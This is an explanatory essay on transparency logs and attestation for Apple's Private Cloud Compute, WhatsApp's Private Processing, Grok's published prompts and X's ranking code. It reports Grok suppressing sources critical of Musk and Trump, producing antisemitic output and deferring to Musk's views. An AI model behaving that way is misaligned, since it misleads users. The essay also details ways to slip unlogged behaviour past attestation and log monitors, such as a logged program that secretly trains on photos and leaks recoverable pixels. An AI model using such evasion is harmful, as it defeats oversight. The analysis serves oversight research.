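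Apple has released source code for only certain key components. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, report that the builds are not reproducible. Nobody outside Apple can therefore rebuild the released source and confirm that it matches the software in use. They also report that the binaries lack symbols, the names programmers give to parts of a program, which makes the code harder to follow.

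Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered the phone's software and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. They then tested how the real servers handle the tokens that entitle a device to use the service. Each device has a long-lived token, which it uses to fetch single-use tokens for individual requests. Apple's published code checks the long-lived token's signature, but the servers accepted the token even after the researchers overwrote its signature with zeros, so the check seems to be switched off. They also found that a single-use token worked between two and five times.

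These faults don't expose anyone's messages, since the tokens mainly protect Apple from unauthorized use of the service. But a careful reader of the published source would have been wrong about what the servers check. If the regulator's published program contained a minimum group size of 100 that the running system ignored, its readers would be misled in the same way, with far worse results.

Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a flaw in how the servers set themselves up. A researcher at the security firm found the flaw using the test environment, and Apple paid $150,000 for the finding. The paper also notes that a function meant to validate part of the configuration was empty in the published source. Apple (2026) has also published a report, covering the year to April 2026, in which the accountants Ernst & Young examined its controls over how it prepares the servers. An audit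 like this can check things that a log of program files cannot show, such as whether staff follow the procedures for installing machines.

Dittmar and colleagues, like Sentry, found problems by experimenting with the software and the live service rather than by following up a suspicious new entry in the log. For this kind of research, the log mainly assures researchers that the release they are examining is one that phones will connect to.

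### Models and settings

Apple protects its model files from tampering the same way it protects its code, so an intruder shouldn't be able to swap the model on a server unnoticed. Outsiders can't study the production model in the test environment, which runs demonstration models, and the production model is not openly available. Dittmar and colleagues ran their experiments on the production model from December 2025 to early March 2026, and Apple announced a new model in January. To check whether the servers had switched to it, they repeated some of their earlier questions and got the same answers.

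Apple can also change some of the servers' settings while they run. In July 2026 the website ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' documents, captured the table of contents of Apple's security guide. It lists a chapter on "runtime-configurable properties" and files that Apple distributes from the cloud to manage the servers' behaviour, and an appendix on the programs that read such settings. Such a setting could explain the inactive signature check, though Dittmar and colleagues don't establish the cause. If a log lists only program releases, outsiders need a separate history of the settings to know what the programs were doing on a given day.

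The same contents list shows how the service has grown. In 2024 Apple described servers that answered one request and kept nothing from it afterward. The guide now includes a conversational agent that keeps a limited amount of information between requests, and a feature that writes descriptions of home security camera recordings. Both may be consistent with the original promises, since users presumably want a chatbot to remember their last question. But outsiders can easily learn of these features only because Apple describes them in the guide, since a new measurement in the log would look the same whether Apple had added a feature or corrected a typo.

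The log of server software also doesn't cover the device's choice of what to send. Dittmar and colleagues found that the device decides in the background whether a task goes to the servers, doesn't tell the user, and offers no setting to keep everything local. Apple could therefore make the phone send more kinds of data by updating its software, without changing the servers.

### Two logged programs and one photograph

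A program can pass every check a phone makes and still keep a copy of the user's data. Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated this in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* with a small imitation of Apple's system. They focused on Apple Reference Image, a recent feature that proves a photograph came from a real camera. The phone sends the raw image to Private Cloud Compute, which checks it and turns it into a signed picture.

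Outsiders can't run their own programs on Apple's production servers, so Husain and Nguyen wrote two of their own to test. The honest program shrinks a photograph, re-encodes it and sends it back. The learning program does the same, but also uses a 64-by-64-pixel version of the photograph for one step of training a neural network, and saves part of the result. The researchers put both programs in a log and had a client check the attestation and the log entry, as a phone would. Both programs passed for all 27 photographs, and the pictures they returned were byte-for-byte identical. When the researchers took the learning program out of the log, the client rejected it, so the checks were working.

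The learning program saved about 48 kilobytes per photograph, and simple arithmetic turns that back into the picture. Write *x* for the list of pixel values. A neuron in the network's first layer multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds the results, and adds one more number, the bias *b*. A training step works out how much the network's error, ℓ, would change if each weight *w* or the bias changed slightly. For a single photograph these quantities are related by

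∂ℓ/∂*w* = (∂ℓ/∂*b*) × *x*

so dividing the values for the weights by the value for the bias gives *x*, as long as the latter isn't zero. Husain and Nguyen recovered all 27 small images almost perfectly. The trick needs a network with this kind of first layer and a training step on one photograph at a time, and it recovers only the version that the network received.

The experiment is less alarming for Apple's users than it may sound. Husain and Nguyen wrote the log entries themselves, and nobody acted as a monitor reading the code, where the extra training step would have stood out. On Apple's servers, the learning program would also have to get its data off the machine. Apple's design discards the storage encryption keys at every restart, which makes any saved data unreadable, and restricts what can leave before then. Husain and Nguyen do not suggest that Apple trains on these photographs.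 They show that a phone's check identifies the program but not what it does, which someone else has to find out.

### Running version 3 under Apple's design

If the company in the regulator example adopts Apple's design, its key server will release the key to the records only to programs in the log. The regulator will therefore have to add version 3, which includes the query on political organising, to the log before it can count any organisers.

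This arrangement is stronger than Apple's in one respect. Apple writes the server software, decides which releases enter the log, and writes the phone software that refuses unlisted releases. If Apple approved and logged a release that kept people's data, their phones would accept it. In the example, the regulator writes the program and the company holds the key. The company has customers who don't want anyone reading their records, and it could demand more than a log entry, such as a privacy commissioner's signature. But a company that could refuse any program it disliked might block a proper query that would expose its failings, so the company and the regulator would need to agree in advance on the grounds for refusal.

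The company's key server would also need to reject old versions. These stay in the log permanently, so if the server checks only whether a program is in the log, the regulator can publicly withdraw version 4 and keep running it. Hof and Carle address a similar problem in Debian, which sometimes has to withdraw a package for legal reasons. The archive adds a signed notice to the log that records what it removed, when and why. The company's server could check for such a notice before releasing the key.

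Apple's publication timetable would let the regulator run code for too long before outsiders could read it. The log would show a program's hash at once, but the program itself could follow up to 90 days later. If the regulator produced a table every month, it could use version 3 to count political organisers three times before anyone outside had read the query, and version 4 would need only one run to cause harm. Apple presumably allows itself the delay because a newly repaired program can show attackers where the flaw was while other devices are still waiting for the same repair. A change to the minimum group size doesn't fix a flaw of that kind, so the company could insist on seeing the program's full text in the log before it releases the key.

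Changes are also easier to find if the published text is source code. Version 2 changes a 0.9 to a 0.6, and anyone can find the line by comparing the two files. If the regulator released only a binary without symbols, the same change would be a few bytes among perhaps millions, with no label to show that they set a threshold for suspicion. A skilled analyst might find it in days or weeks. With the source and a reproducible build, a volunteer could find it in minutes and be sure that it was in the program that ran.

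Reviewers who can read a program's source code may still miss a change in its scope if the program relies on a model. The regulator's program scores accounts for their interest in bioweapons, and a neural network would probably do the scoring. Suppose the regulator leaves the threshold at 0.9 but retrains the network, and the new network gives higher scores to biology students and to people who discuss protests. This has an effect like that of versions 2 and 3 together, but the source code stays the same and only the model file changes, with small shifts in millions of numbers. Husain and Nguyen warn reviewers of Apple's system that a network's weights can produce complicated behaviour that isn't visible in the structure of the code.

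The practical way to judge such a change is to run the old and new versions on the same data. If the regulator published the network, outsiders could do this with invented accounts, but people seeking help with bioweapons could also use it to practise avoiding detection. The company could instead run both versions on the same month of real records inside the sealed machine and publish only the total number of accounts each one flags. Because the records are the same, any difference between the totals must come from the program. Readers of the regulator's table could then distinguish a lower threshold from a surge in dangerous questions, which they couldn't do with version 2.

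## WhatsApp's Private Processing: what the logged fingerprint left out

Private Processing, a system much like Apple's, runs AI features for Meta's messaging app WhatsApp in enclaves. Phones reject any enclave whose software isn't in a log kept by a separate company, Cloudflare. Two security firms examined the system before its launch and found several ways a Meta employee could have changed what the enclaves did without the change appearing in the log.

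### How a phone gets a summary

WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the phones in a conversation can read them. Somebody who comes back to 200 unread messages in a group chat may want a summary, but the language models that write summaries run on servers, which need to read the text. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper that the company last updated in October 2026, describes how the system handles a request:

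1. The user asks for a summary. Meta can't send anyone's messages to the system on its own initiative.
2. The phone connects through a relay that another company, Fastly, operates. As in Apple's system, this is meant to prevent anyone from steering a chosen person to a particular machine.
3. An enclave on that server sends the phone an attestation of its software, with Cloudflare's signatures on the measurements.
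4. If every check passes, the phone encrypts the messages for that enclave. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The enclave passes the messages to language models in other enclaves and returns the result. None of the enclaves keeps the messages afterwards.

The system used two kinds of model when outsiders reviewed it. Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) report in *Security and Privacy Assessment* that one wrote the summary and the other, the "output guard", checked whether it complied with Meta's standards.

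### What Cloudflare records

When Meta releases a new version of a component, it sends the hash to Cloudflare, which adds it to a numbered list and returns a timestamped signature. Meta names five kinds of entry in the list: program files, lists of revoked versions, the identities of approved servers, models, and prompts. Researchers whom Meta accepts can examine the first three. Models and prompts are private, so the public sees only their hashes.

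Cloudflare keeps a separate list for each purpose. One list holds "thresholds for integrity checks", which resemble, at least in name, the 0.9 in the regulator's program. If Meta lowered such a threshold, a new hash would appear, but Meta does not specify in its description whether researchers may see the number.

An outside log keeper is supposed to stop Meta from rewriting the record. Yet this log has no Merkle tree, and Meta's own footnote calls it "a simple log maintained by a third party". Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*, explain the consequence. Each entry has its own number and signature, but nothing ties it to the entry before. Cloudflare could therefore present a split view that differed only at entry 500, and two readers would find out only by comparing that entry itself. In a Merkle log, they could compare just the latest checkpoint. Hess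 and colleagues suggested a simple chain as a first step:

D(*n* + 1) = H(D(*n*) ‖ T(*n* + 1))

Here T(*n* + 1) is the new entry and D(*n*) is a running hash of everything before it, so two readers who agree on the latest D agree on the whole history. Meta replied that cheating would already require two companies, and that future versions would let outsiders verify the log cryptographically. The footnote was still there in October 2026.

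Users can help check the log. WhatsApp can produce a report listing the hashes a phone accepted, with Cloudflare's signatures and entry numbers, and a user could compare these with what Cloudflare shows everyone else. The feature is off by default, and few people are likely to turn it on.

Cloudflare's independence is also limited. Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that its contract is with Meta, not WhatsApp's users, so the users' main protection is the damage that a discovered fraud would do to Cloudflare's reputation. The regulator in the example could hire a log keeper on the same terms, but it would be better for the company or a privacy commissioner to hire one, so that the log keeper doesn't depend on the regulator for its fees.

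### Prompts that the public knows only by their hashes

A prompt is the written instruction that a model receives along with the messages. Bakos Lang and colleagues found three in use, one for summarising long conversations, one for short conversations, and one for the output guard. They read all three and judged them fit for their tasks.

The output guard's prompt is close to a disclosure rule written in plain language, because it sets out which summaries are acceptable. A few extra words could make the guard treat any summary that mentions a protest as unacceptable. The log would show a new hash, but outsiders couldn't tell from it whether Meta had made this change or corrected a comma. Some companies publish their prompts in full, which at least lets outsiders read the changes.

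In this case a bad prompt would distort or suppress a summary but wouldn't leak it, since the summary goes only to the person who asked. A bad prompt could leak information through web search, which some of the newer features use. A model in the enclave writes a search query from the user's request and the conversation, and the enclave sends the query unencrypted to Meta, which forwards it to a search engine. Meta limits each query to 100 characters and each request to five queries. It also says it designed the model and its prompts to put only the minimum necessary information into a query.

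Five 100-character queries can hold a name, an address and a diagnosis. The wording of a private prompt partly determines what goes into them, so that prompt is a disclosure rule. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, and it shows the user each one and lets her turn search off. However, she can see that a query revealed too much only after it has left the enclave.

Bakos Lang and colleagues suggest that Meta could deposit its private files with a third party, so that if someone later raised a concern, Meta could prove exactly what the enclaves had been running. A deposit would settle a dispute about an old prompt, but someone would have to suspect the prompt first, and a hash gives them little reason to.

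### Two reviews before launch

Meta hired both firms and gave them access to source code that the public can't see. Bakos Lang and colleagues, from the security firm NCC Group, spent 115 person-days on the system in the first half of 2025. They mostly read source code but also ran some tests in development environments. Of their 21 findings, Meta fixed 16, left one unfixed because of planned development work, and accepted the risk of the other four.

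Hess and colleagues, a team of six consultants from Trail of Bits, did their main review in February 2025. They spent two engineer-weeks on the design, six on the infrastructure and four on the code. They assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access to the servers, and they tested the enclave software by running it with altered inputs. They found 28 issues, eight of them high severity, and checked the fixes in April and May. By the end, Meta had resolved 16 issues and partly resolved four. It left eight unresolved, all of which the reviewers rated as low severity or informational, and gave its reasons for each.

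Two of the partly resolved issues were high severity. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the software, and phones accepted attestations from any suitable AMD processor, including processors outside Meta's control whose keys had leaked. Meta now logs the identities of its approved processors, but outsiders can't confirm that those machines are intact.

Neither firm examined Cloudflare's side of the system, but they found problems that someone with only the public log would have been unlikely to notice, because the log would have looked normal.

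### Checks that accepted too much

Several of the problems were in how phones and enclaves used the log. Cloudflare kept separate lists, some for testing, and phones didn't check which list an entry came from. An insider could therefore have recorded altered software in a test list that nobody monitored, and phones would have treated it as approved. Hess and colleagues rated this high severity. WhatsApp now accepts entries only from lists that Meta has named in the app. The regulator's log would need the same protection, because a script that checks the main list for small group sizes would miss version 4 if the regulator had filed it as a test.

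Log entries also never expired. Phones would accept any version that Cloudflare had ever signed, even if researchers had since found a serious flaw in it, so an insider could have brought back an old version without a new entry. Bakos Lang and colleagues rated this as a medium risk and listed it among their three most notable findings, while Hess and colleagues classed it as informational. The higher rating seems right for a log of rules, because a rule that the regulator has withdrawn is often one that people objected to.

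Meta responded by giving each kind of entry a lifetime based on how often it expects to replace the component. Entries for software images last for weeks, and entries for models last for months. Meta also publishes a list of revoked versions every three hours, and Cloudflare's signature on each list expires after 24 hours. Under these settings, a regulator that revoked version 4 could keep running it for up to about a day by giving the enclave the previous list. If the regulator let version 4 expire instead of revoking it, it could keep using it for weeks, or for months if the change was in a model file.

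Expiry also lets readers work out which versions could still be running, because any version used beyond its lifetime needs a fresh signature with a new entry number. This requires a clock that whoever runs the server can't set back. Meta says its enclaves now get the time from an authenticated source when they start, then count forward with a timer that the server can't influence.

An enclave was also supposed to compare its model and prompt files with the log before it started work. When Hess and colleagues altered a file so that it no longer matched, the check reported an error, but the main service started anyway. An insider could have used this to run a changed prompt with no matching log entry, and users couldn't have detected it. Meta fixed the fault, and the service no longer starts if the check fails.

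In *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, its later account of the review, Trail of Bits says that negative testing could have caught many of the issues. In a negative test, engineers supply a wrong input and check that the system rejects it. The company in the regulator example could do this every month by trying to run an unlogged program on its records. If the key server releases the key to that program, the log isn't protecting the records.

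One gap in the hashing of prompts remained. Meta stores related private files in a folder, and at the time of the review it computed the hash of a folder with two files, A and B, as

H(H(A) ‖ H(B))

The logged hash covered the files' contents but not their names. An insider could have renamed files so that the enclave used a text for a different purpose from the one reviewers had seen, without changing the hash. For example, if the regulator kept the number 100 in one file and the number 1 in another, the hash would fix both numbers but not which of them was the minimum group size.

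Meta left this unresolved, saying that private files cannot contain code that runs in the enclave and that its internal controls make the problem hard to exploit. The first reason is a good answer to concerns about hidden programs, but a poor one for a log of rules, where changing a number or sentence does harm even though no code is added. Hashing the names together with the contents would fix the problem.

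### Images that outsiders could not rebuild

Researchers can download the logged software images, but Meta's builds, like Apple's, were not reproducible. Meta's engineers also compiled one start-up component by hand. Hess and colleagues concluded that a single engineer could have added malicious code that even Meta's security staff would probably never have found.

The altered image would still have had its own log entry, but the entry would have looked like any other update. The original build process failed even the standard that Hess and colleagues applied, which they call "eventual transparency". That standard allows malicious code to run as long as somebody is likely to discover it eventually.

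Meta has since automated its builds so it can trace each program file to recorded source code or a recorded hash. It has also moved parts of the system to open-source software. These changes mainly help Meta police its own staff. Outsiders still couldn't rebuild a complete image when the review ended, and Trail of Bits later wrote that full reproducibility remained a challenge.

### Settings outside the measurement

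Two high-severity findings concerned information that the enclave used but the hardware never measured. Meta put details the enclave needed from its host server, such as network addresses, in a settings file that the enclave read after the hardware had taken the measurement. The file could control more than those details, so somebody who controlled the server could have used it to change which code ran in the enclave. The server also supplied tables that describe the computer's hardware to the operating system, and altered tables could have exposed the enclave's memory. In both cases the phone would have received a valid attestation with a measurement that was in the log.

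Meta fixed both faults. It added the expected hash of the hardware tables to the measured software, which now rejects any tables that don't match. Changing the tables therefore changes the measurement and requires a new log entry. The settings file remains outside the measurement, but the enclave now accepts only a fixed set of settings. Each value can have at most 50 characters, which must be letters, digits, dots, dashes or underscores.

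The limit on settings removes the danger that Hess and colleagues found, because nobody can fit a harmful instruction into such a value. It would not protect the regulator's minimum group size, because "100" and "1" are both short strings of digits and either would pass. When the value itself is the rule, the measured software has to either include it or reject any value below 100.

Meta does measure one disclosure rule, a list of patterns that text messages must match to leave the enclave. Its engineers can't log in to a running enclave, so they rely on the error messages it sends out. According to Meta, the list is part of the measured image, so allowing another kind of message would require a new image and a new log entry.

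The rule for numerical counters is looser. Meta considers the counters from its applications safe to release without further filtering in the enclave, because they contain only numbers and no user data, and its staff review them. A configuration outside the enclave then selects which counters go to Meta's monitoring system. That may be reasonable for counts of errors and requests, but the answers released in the regulator's system are also counts, so an exemption for numbers would cover the entire table.

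Trail of Bits' lesson for engineers is "Never trust data outside your measurement". It also matters to people who rely on a public log, because a regulator who kept the threshold, the query list and the minimum group size in an unmeasured file could make all the changes in versions 2, 3 and 4 without adding an entry.

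## Grok's prompts and X's ranking code: publication without proof of use

Phones running WhatsApp can confirm that a prompt is in the log, although the public can't read it. By contrast, Elon Musk's company xAI publishes the prompts of its chatbot Grok on the code-sharing site GitHub, where his social network X also publishes code that ranks its users' posts. Anyone can read the prompts and code and follow their changes, but nothing proves that the companies' servers use them.

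### Three incidents in six months

In February 2025 several users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, the standing instruction it receives before each conversation, that told it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". They could find the line because xAI let people see the prompt. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the line without asking anyone, and argued that the system was "working as it should" because xAI removed the line as soon as people complained.

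He had a point, since users of a chatbot with a secret prompt would have seen only that its answers were oddly protective of two men. But Grok's users found the line only after it had begun to affect Grok's answers. A log with attestation would have recorded when the line took effect and when xAI withdrew it. The log would probably not have stopped the employee, because someone who can change a prompt alone can presumably log the change alone. To stop him, xAI would have needed a rule that a second person must approve each entry.

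In May 2025 another unauthorised edit led Grok to make racially charged statements. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, reports that xAI responded by publishing its prompts on GitHub and promising to keep them up to date. If Grok's servers had accepted only logged prompts, whoever made the edit would have had to publish it first, and a monitor might have caught it before Grok posted anything. The log entry would still have looked the same as an authorised one from xAI.

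GitHub offers some of what an append-only log does, because the hash of each commit (a saved set of changes) also covers the commit before it. However, the owner can replace the history on the site, and no witness signs it. GitHub also cannot detect a prompt that nobody uploads.

In July 2025 Grok began producing antisemitic tropes. xAI blamed a system prompt that included the words "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was missing from the published history. xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate the updates.

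Outsiders couldn't tell why the text was missing. Staff may have forgotten to upload a version, the text may have come from a prompt that xAI didn't publish, or another program may have inserted it. Readers could spot the omission only because xAI itself quoted the missing text. Still, they had a version history of the prompts to check it against, which most chatbot companies don't provide.

An attested log would have helped most in this episode, because Grok could not have used the text until xAI had published it. Readers still might not have objected, because an instruction to be blunt looks fairly harmless. If xAI's explanation is correct, they would have had to test the instruction on the model to find out that it could produce antisemitic output.

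Willison's post was mainly about a user's discovery that Grok 4 Heavy, available only on a $300-a-month plan, would not show its prompt. Willison took this for a deliberate restriction, but later added that it might be a bug in the interface, which failed to display text containing certain tags. This correction doesn't affect his finding about the missing text. He also warned that a prompt another user had extracted from Heavy might be the ordinary Grok 4 prompt, picked up in a web search. A prompt extracted from a model is therefore poor evidence of its actual instructions.

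When xAI did upload its changes, outsiders could read the exact wording of a fix, whereas WhatsApp's log would have shown them only a new hash for each change. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said on the subject. When asked for its surname, it searched the web and found a meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler". Willison (2025) linked to the commits that addressed both faults. They added a line requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis" and another instructing it not to trust the web or X on questions about its own identity.

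### Text inserted into a template

The file that xAI changed to fix the surname problem ends in ".j2", the usual extension for templates in a tool called Jinja. A template has fixed wording and named gaps, called variables, which a program fills each time it uses the template. A variable might be filled with the date or the user's name, but it could also be filled with a paragraph of instructions from a database. The model's instructions could then change while the published template stayed the same.

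Suppose the regulator in the bioweapons example publishes this rule: "Count the accounts that ask about TOPIC, and release the count for groups of at least MINIMUM." On Monday its program sets TOPIC to "bioweapons" and MINIMUM to 100. On Tuesday it sets them to "political organising" and 1. The regulator has now made the changes from versions 3 and 4, but its public record still shows one version.

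Attesting to the program and the template would not expose this, for the same reason that WhatsApp's measurement did not cover the settings file. Logging the completed text wouldn't work for a chatbot, because that text includes the user's messages. It would be better for the program to fill the template's gaps with any message from a user, but with wording from the company only if the hash of that wording was in the log. Someone would have to read the program to check that the company couldn't pass off its own wording as a user's.

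xAI does publish some inserted text. The Future of Life Institute found that the repository included the passages xAI adds at the start of requests from outside developers who use its models. Of the eight companies in the comparison, made some time after the summer of 2025, only xAI and Anthropic published system prompts for their leading chatbots. Anthropic had done so since August 2024 and kept a record of changes, although it left out the descriptions of the tools its models could use. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and three Chinese companies published nothing of the kind.

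### X's code and its timetable

X, then called Twitter, first published part of the code for its "For You" feed on 31 March 2023. The system predicted how likely a user was to like a post, reply to it and so on. It multiplied each probability by a weight, added the results, and ranked posts by the total. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called the weights the most important thing Twitter revealed, and noted that they weren't in the code. Engineers adjusted the weights so often that they stored them elsewhere, so Twitter had to publish them separately.

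Outsiders learned from the release that the code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, while the subscription page advertised priority only for their replies. Solomon Messing, in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, described the release as highly redacted but saw nothing to suggest that the published parts were fake. This was an expert's impression, and he had no way to compare the published code with the code running on Twitter's servers.

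Musk had promised regular updates. *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that none ever came, though Narayanan had noticed one change to the weights file soon after the release. On 10 January 2026, Musk promised to publish the code for a new version of the system within seven days. *X's algorithm source code drops* (PPC Land, 2026) records his promise that this would "be repeated every 4 weeks, with comprehensive developer notes". X announced the release on 20 January.

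The first update was due in mid-February. In May, BeInCrypto's *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise* found that the repository had not changed since January. X published an update on 15 May, with notes on seven changes, and a much larger one on 13 August. A four-weekly schedule would have produced seven updates by then instead of two.

X's missed deadlines matter less than the changes its releases omit even when they are on time. Each release shows the code at only one point in time. X could have altered its ranking fifty times between January and May, and a reader who compared the two releases would have seen only the net difference. A rule that X introduced in February and dropped in April would have appeared in neither release. If users' apps had refused feeds from unlogged software, X would have had to log every change before using it, so it could not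 have published an update late.

The January release also omitted the weights that X had disclosed in 2023, from which readers could work out that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that drew a response from the author as much as 75. According to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), X withheld the weights "for security reasons", along with information about the training data. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Engadget that such releases create a pretence of openness, because people believe they can use them for oversight when they can't. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* credits X with disclosing more than other social networks, but also says that nobody could use the release to check whether the feed favoured certain political content.

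Thickstun's criticism seems right about any claim that X doesn't do something, since the code for it could be in a part X didn't publish. But it is too harsh on what readers can find in the published part, as the boost for subscribers shows.

### Rules that a model has learned

The 2026 system also has fewer rules to publish. X (2026) says that engineers have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". A model called Phoenix, based on the same design as Grok, uses what a user has liked, answered, shared or blocked to predict how likely they are to take each of 15 actions on a candidate post, such as liking it or complaining about it.

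Narayanan's analysis shows that the 2023 formula already used predictions from trained models, although Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz, told Engadget that the older version just counted real likes and shares. The versions differ mainly in what the models receive. According to heise, engineers used to define hundreds of features by hand, such as whether a post contained pictures or how many followers its author had. Outsiders could at least check that list to see what the system took into account. Phoenix instead learns patterns from users' behaviour and stores them as numbers that no one can read as rules.

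Suppose X wanted to show fewer posts about strikes. If the ranking used written rules, an engineer would add a line that lowered those posts' scores, and a reader of the code could find it. With a learned model, X could get a similar result by deleting most of the likes on those posts from the training data. The published code wouldn't change, as with the regulator's retrained network. The same bias could arise by accident if the users in the training data rarely liked them. Thickstun says even X's own engineers can't see the decisions made inside such a network.

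X's update in May included a miniature trained model with only two layers. Outsiders can use it to run the ranking process from start to finish, but not to determine how the full-sized model would rank a given post. Twitter had a good reason to withhold its models in 2023, because releasing them would have violated users' privacy.

If X logged a hash of the full model, as Meta does, outsiders would learn how often X replaced the model, but not which kinds of posts it ranks higher. Narayanan argues that data matter much more than code here, because models trained on the same data with different algorithms usually behave more alike than models trained on different data with the same algorithm. The regulator that scores accounts for interest in bioweapons should therefore log a commitment to its training examples and their labels, as well as to the finished network. An investigator allowed to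 see the examples could later check whether staff had labelled protest organisers as suspicious.

### The August release

In July 2026 Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase, "with no exceptions", and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that X was running the published code. Ten days later, IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任* (2026) noted that he had not named the auditors or explained how the audit would work.

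On 13 August, X published the current weights, the code that trains and runs Phoenix, and the filters that limit a post's visibility, but not the entire codebase. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists the weights for predicted actions as 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the link to the post, and −234 for a complaint.

Some readers concluded that one complaint cancels 468 likes, because a complaint has a weight of 234 and a like has a weight of 0.5. X corrected them the next day. The weights are multiplied by the probabilities that a particular viewer will complain about or like a post, and a complaint is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like. If the chance of a like is 10%, it adds 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to the score, while a complaint that is a thousand times less likely subtracts 0.0001 × 234, or about 0.023. These readers had the correct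 weights but misjudged their effect, and readers of the regulator's threshold of 0.6 could easily misjudge its effect too.

The filters are easier to understand. They attach labels to posts, and each label has a fixed consequence. A label named "for emergency use only" puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. The rule doesn't show who may apply this label or how often anyone has, but readers can now ask X. X is also testing a tool that gives some users a summary of the labels on their own accounts and posts. Social Media Today reports that Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, suggested that people give the code and their account data to a language model and ask what is limiting their reach.

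Such an answer is reliable only if the published code matches what runs on X's servers. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that some researchers, whom X did not name, saw the code before its release, but seeing it would not have shown them what the servers were running. Even the audit Musk promised would establish a match only for the day of the visit. In October, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that he had announced two further changes to the ranking, so an August audit would already have been out of date. Attestation repeats the check at every connection, without an auditor.

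The log would have to cover the weights as well as the code, since X's engineers can adjust the weights without changing the code. Frequent adjustments would make the log long, and monitors might stop reading it, as Cloudflare's staff did with their certificate alerts. X could make the log easier to follow by recording small adjustments separately from changes to the filters.

Antipov notes that some of the published settings depend on a user's experimental group. X may therefore have several rules in force at once, and a user who has read all of them still doesn't know which one ranks her own feed. The regulator could exploit the same uncertainty by logging versions 1 and 4 as parallel trials, then running version 1 in nine towns and version 4 in the tenth. Both versions would be in the log and pass attestation. People in the tenth town would learn that the regulator was releasing facts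 about individuals, but not that the facts were about them, unless each entry also had to state whose records the version covers.

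## Blocklists that must stay secret: checking a query set without reading it

X chose to publish the filters that limit a post's visibility, but some query sets must stay secret. Many online services compare uploaded pictures with a list of known images of child sexual abuse. In the United States, much of that list comes from the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). Boston University's *The Broken Promise of Apple's Announced Forbidden-photo Reporting System* (2021) explains that NCMEC gives companies a hash of each image because they can't legally store the images, and that it shares the hashes in confidence. According to Lexipol, a company that trains police officers, NCMEC had shared more than 9.8 million hashes by 2024. The public can't read the list or lawfully view the images behind it.

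Other lists stop working once offenders can read them. The messaging app Signal publishes almost all of its code but keeps its spam filter closed, because "spammers would just read it and adjust their tactics". *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023) gives this example and two more reasons for secrecy. An entry may contain personal information, and a list of dangerous web addresses may embarrass a well-known site that has been hacked. A regulator could perhaps publish a list of suspicious phrases after some years, but nobody can ever publish a collection of illegal images.

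A secret list also makes it easy to hide a change in what the audit searches for. If someone adds a political cartoon to a list of abuse images, the audit code stays the same and the new entry looks like any other hash. This was one of the fears about Apple's plan to compare users' iCloud photos with a secret list, which it announced in 2021 and later withdrew. Researchers have since designed ways to check such a list without reading it.

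### From a signed entry to a logged list

Thomas and colleagues, all at Google, designed a protocol that lets a phone check whether a file, picture or web address is on a blocklist, without revealing anything about the other entries to the phone or anything about the item to the list's operator. None of the eight earlier designs they compared, including Apple's, could prove who had put an entry on the list or that everyone had the same list. They take no position on whether anyone should deploy their protocol.

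The protocol splits the rule-setter's job in two. Curators, such as child protection groups or security firms, decide which items are harmful. An enforcer, such as the maker of a messaging app, chooses which of the curators' entries to use and runs the system. The two sides build the list as follows:

1. A curator computes the hash of a harmful file, *h* = H(file), and signs it.
2. The enforcer collects signed hashes and applies its own policy, for example that at least two curators must have signed an entry.
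3. The enforcer picks a secret number *B*, which it uses for the whole list, and computes a blinded entry for each hash: *C* = H(*h*^*B* ‖ "id").
4. From the same *h*^*B* it derives a key, *K* = H_key(*h*^*B* ‖ "key"), and encrypts the curators' signatures with it.
5. It sends every phone the full list of blinded entries and encrypted signatures.
6. It hashes the whole list into one value and adds that value to a public Merkle log.
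7. Each phone recomputes the value from the list it received. It checks the signatures on the log's checkpoint and asks for an inclusion proof that the value is the newest entry. If any check fails, it rejects the list.

In step 3, *h* is an element of a mathematical group in which anyone can compute *h*^*B* from *h* and *B*, but nobody can feasibly recover *B* from *h* and *h*^*B*. The blinding is necessary because readers could test guesses against plain hashes, as with the regulator's hashed minimum group size. With blinded entries, they need the enforcer's help for each guess, and the enforcer can limit how often they ask. The enforcer also encrypts the signatures, because readers could otherwise use a curator's public key to test guesses against them.

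Step 7 also rules out old versions of the list, which WhatsApp's phones originally accepted. An old list fails because its hash is no longer the newest entry in the log, provided the phone also requires a recent checkpoint. Curators also need a way to withdraw an entry, but they can't take back a signature. Thomas and colleagues suggest that curators either change their keys regularly or date their signatures, so that phones ignore old signatures.

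### Looking up a file without revealing it

Suppose a phone is about to send a file with hash *h*. To search its copy of the list it needs *h*^*B*, but only the enforcer knows *B*, and the phone must not reveal *h*. It gets the value in one exchange:

- The phone picks a random number *A* and sends *h*^*A*.
- The enforcer raises this to the power *B* and returns *h*^(*AB*).
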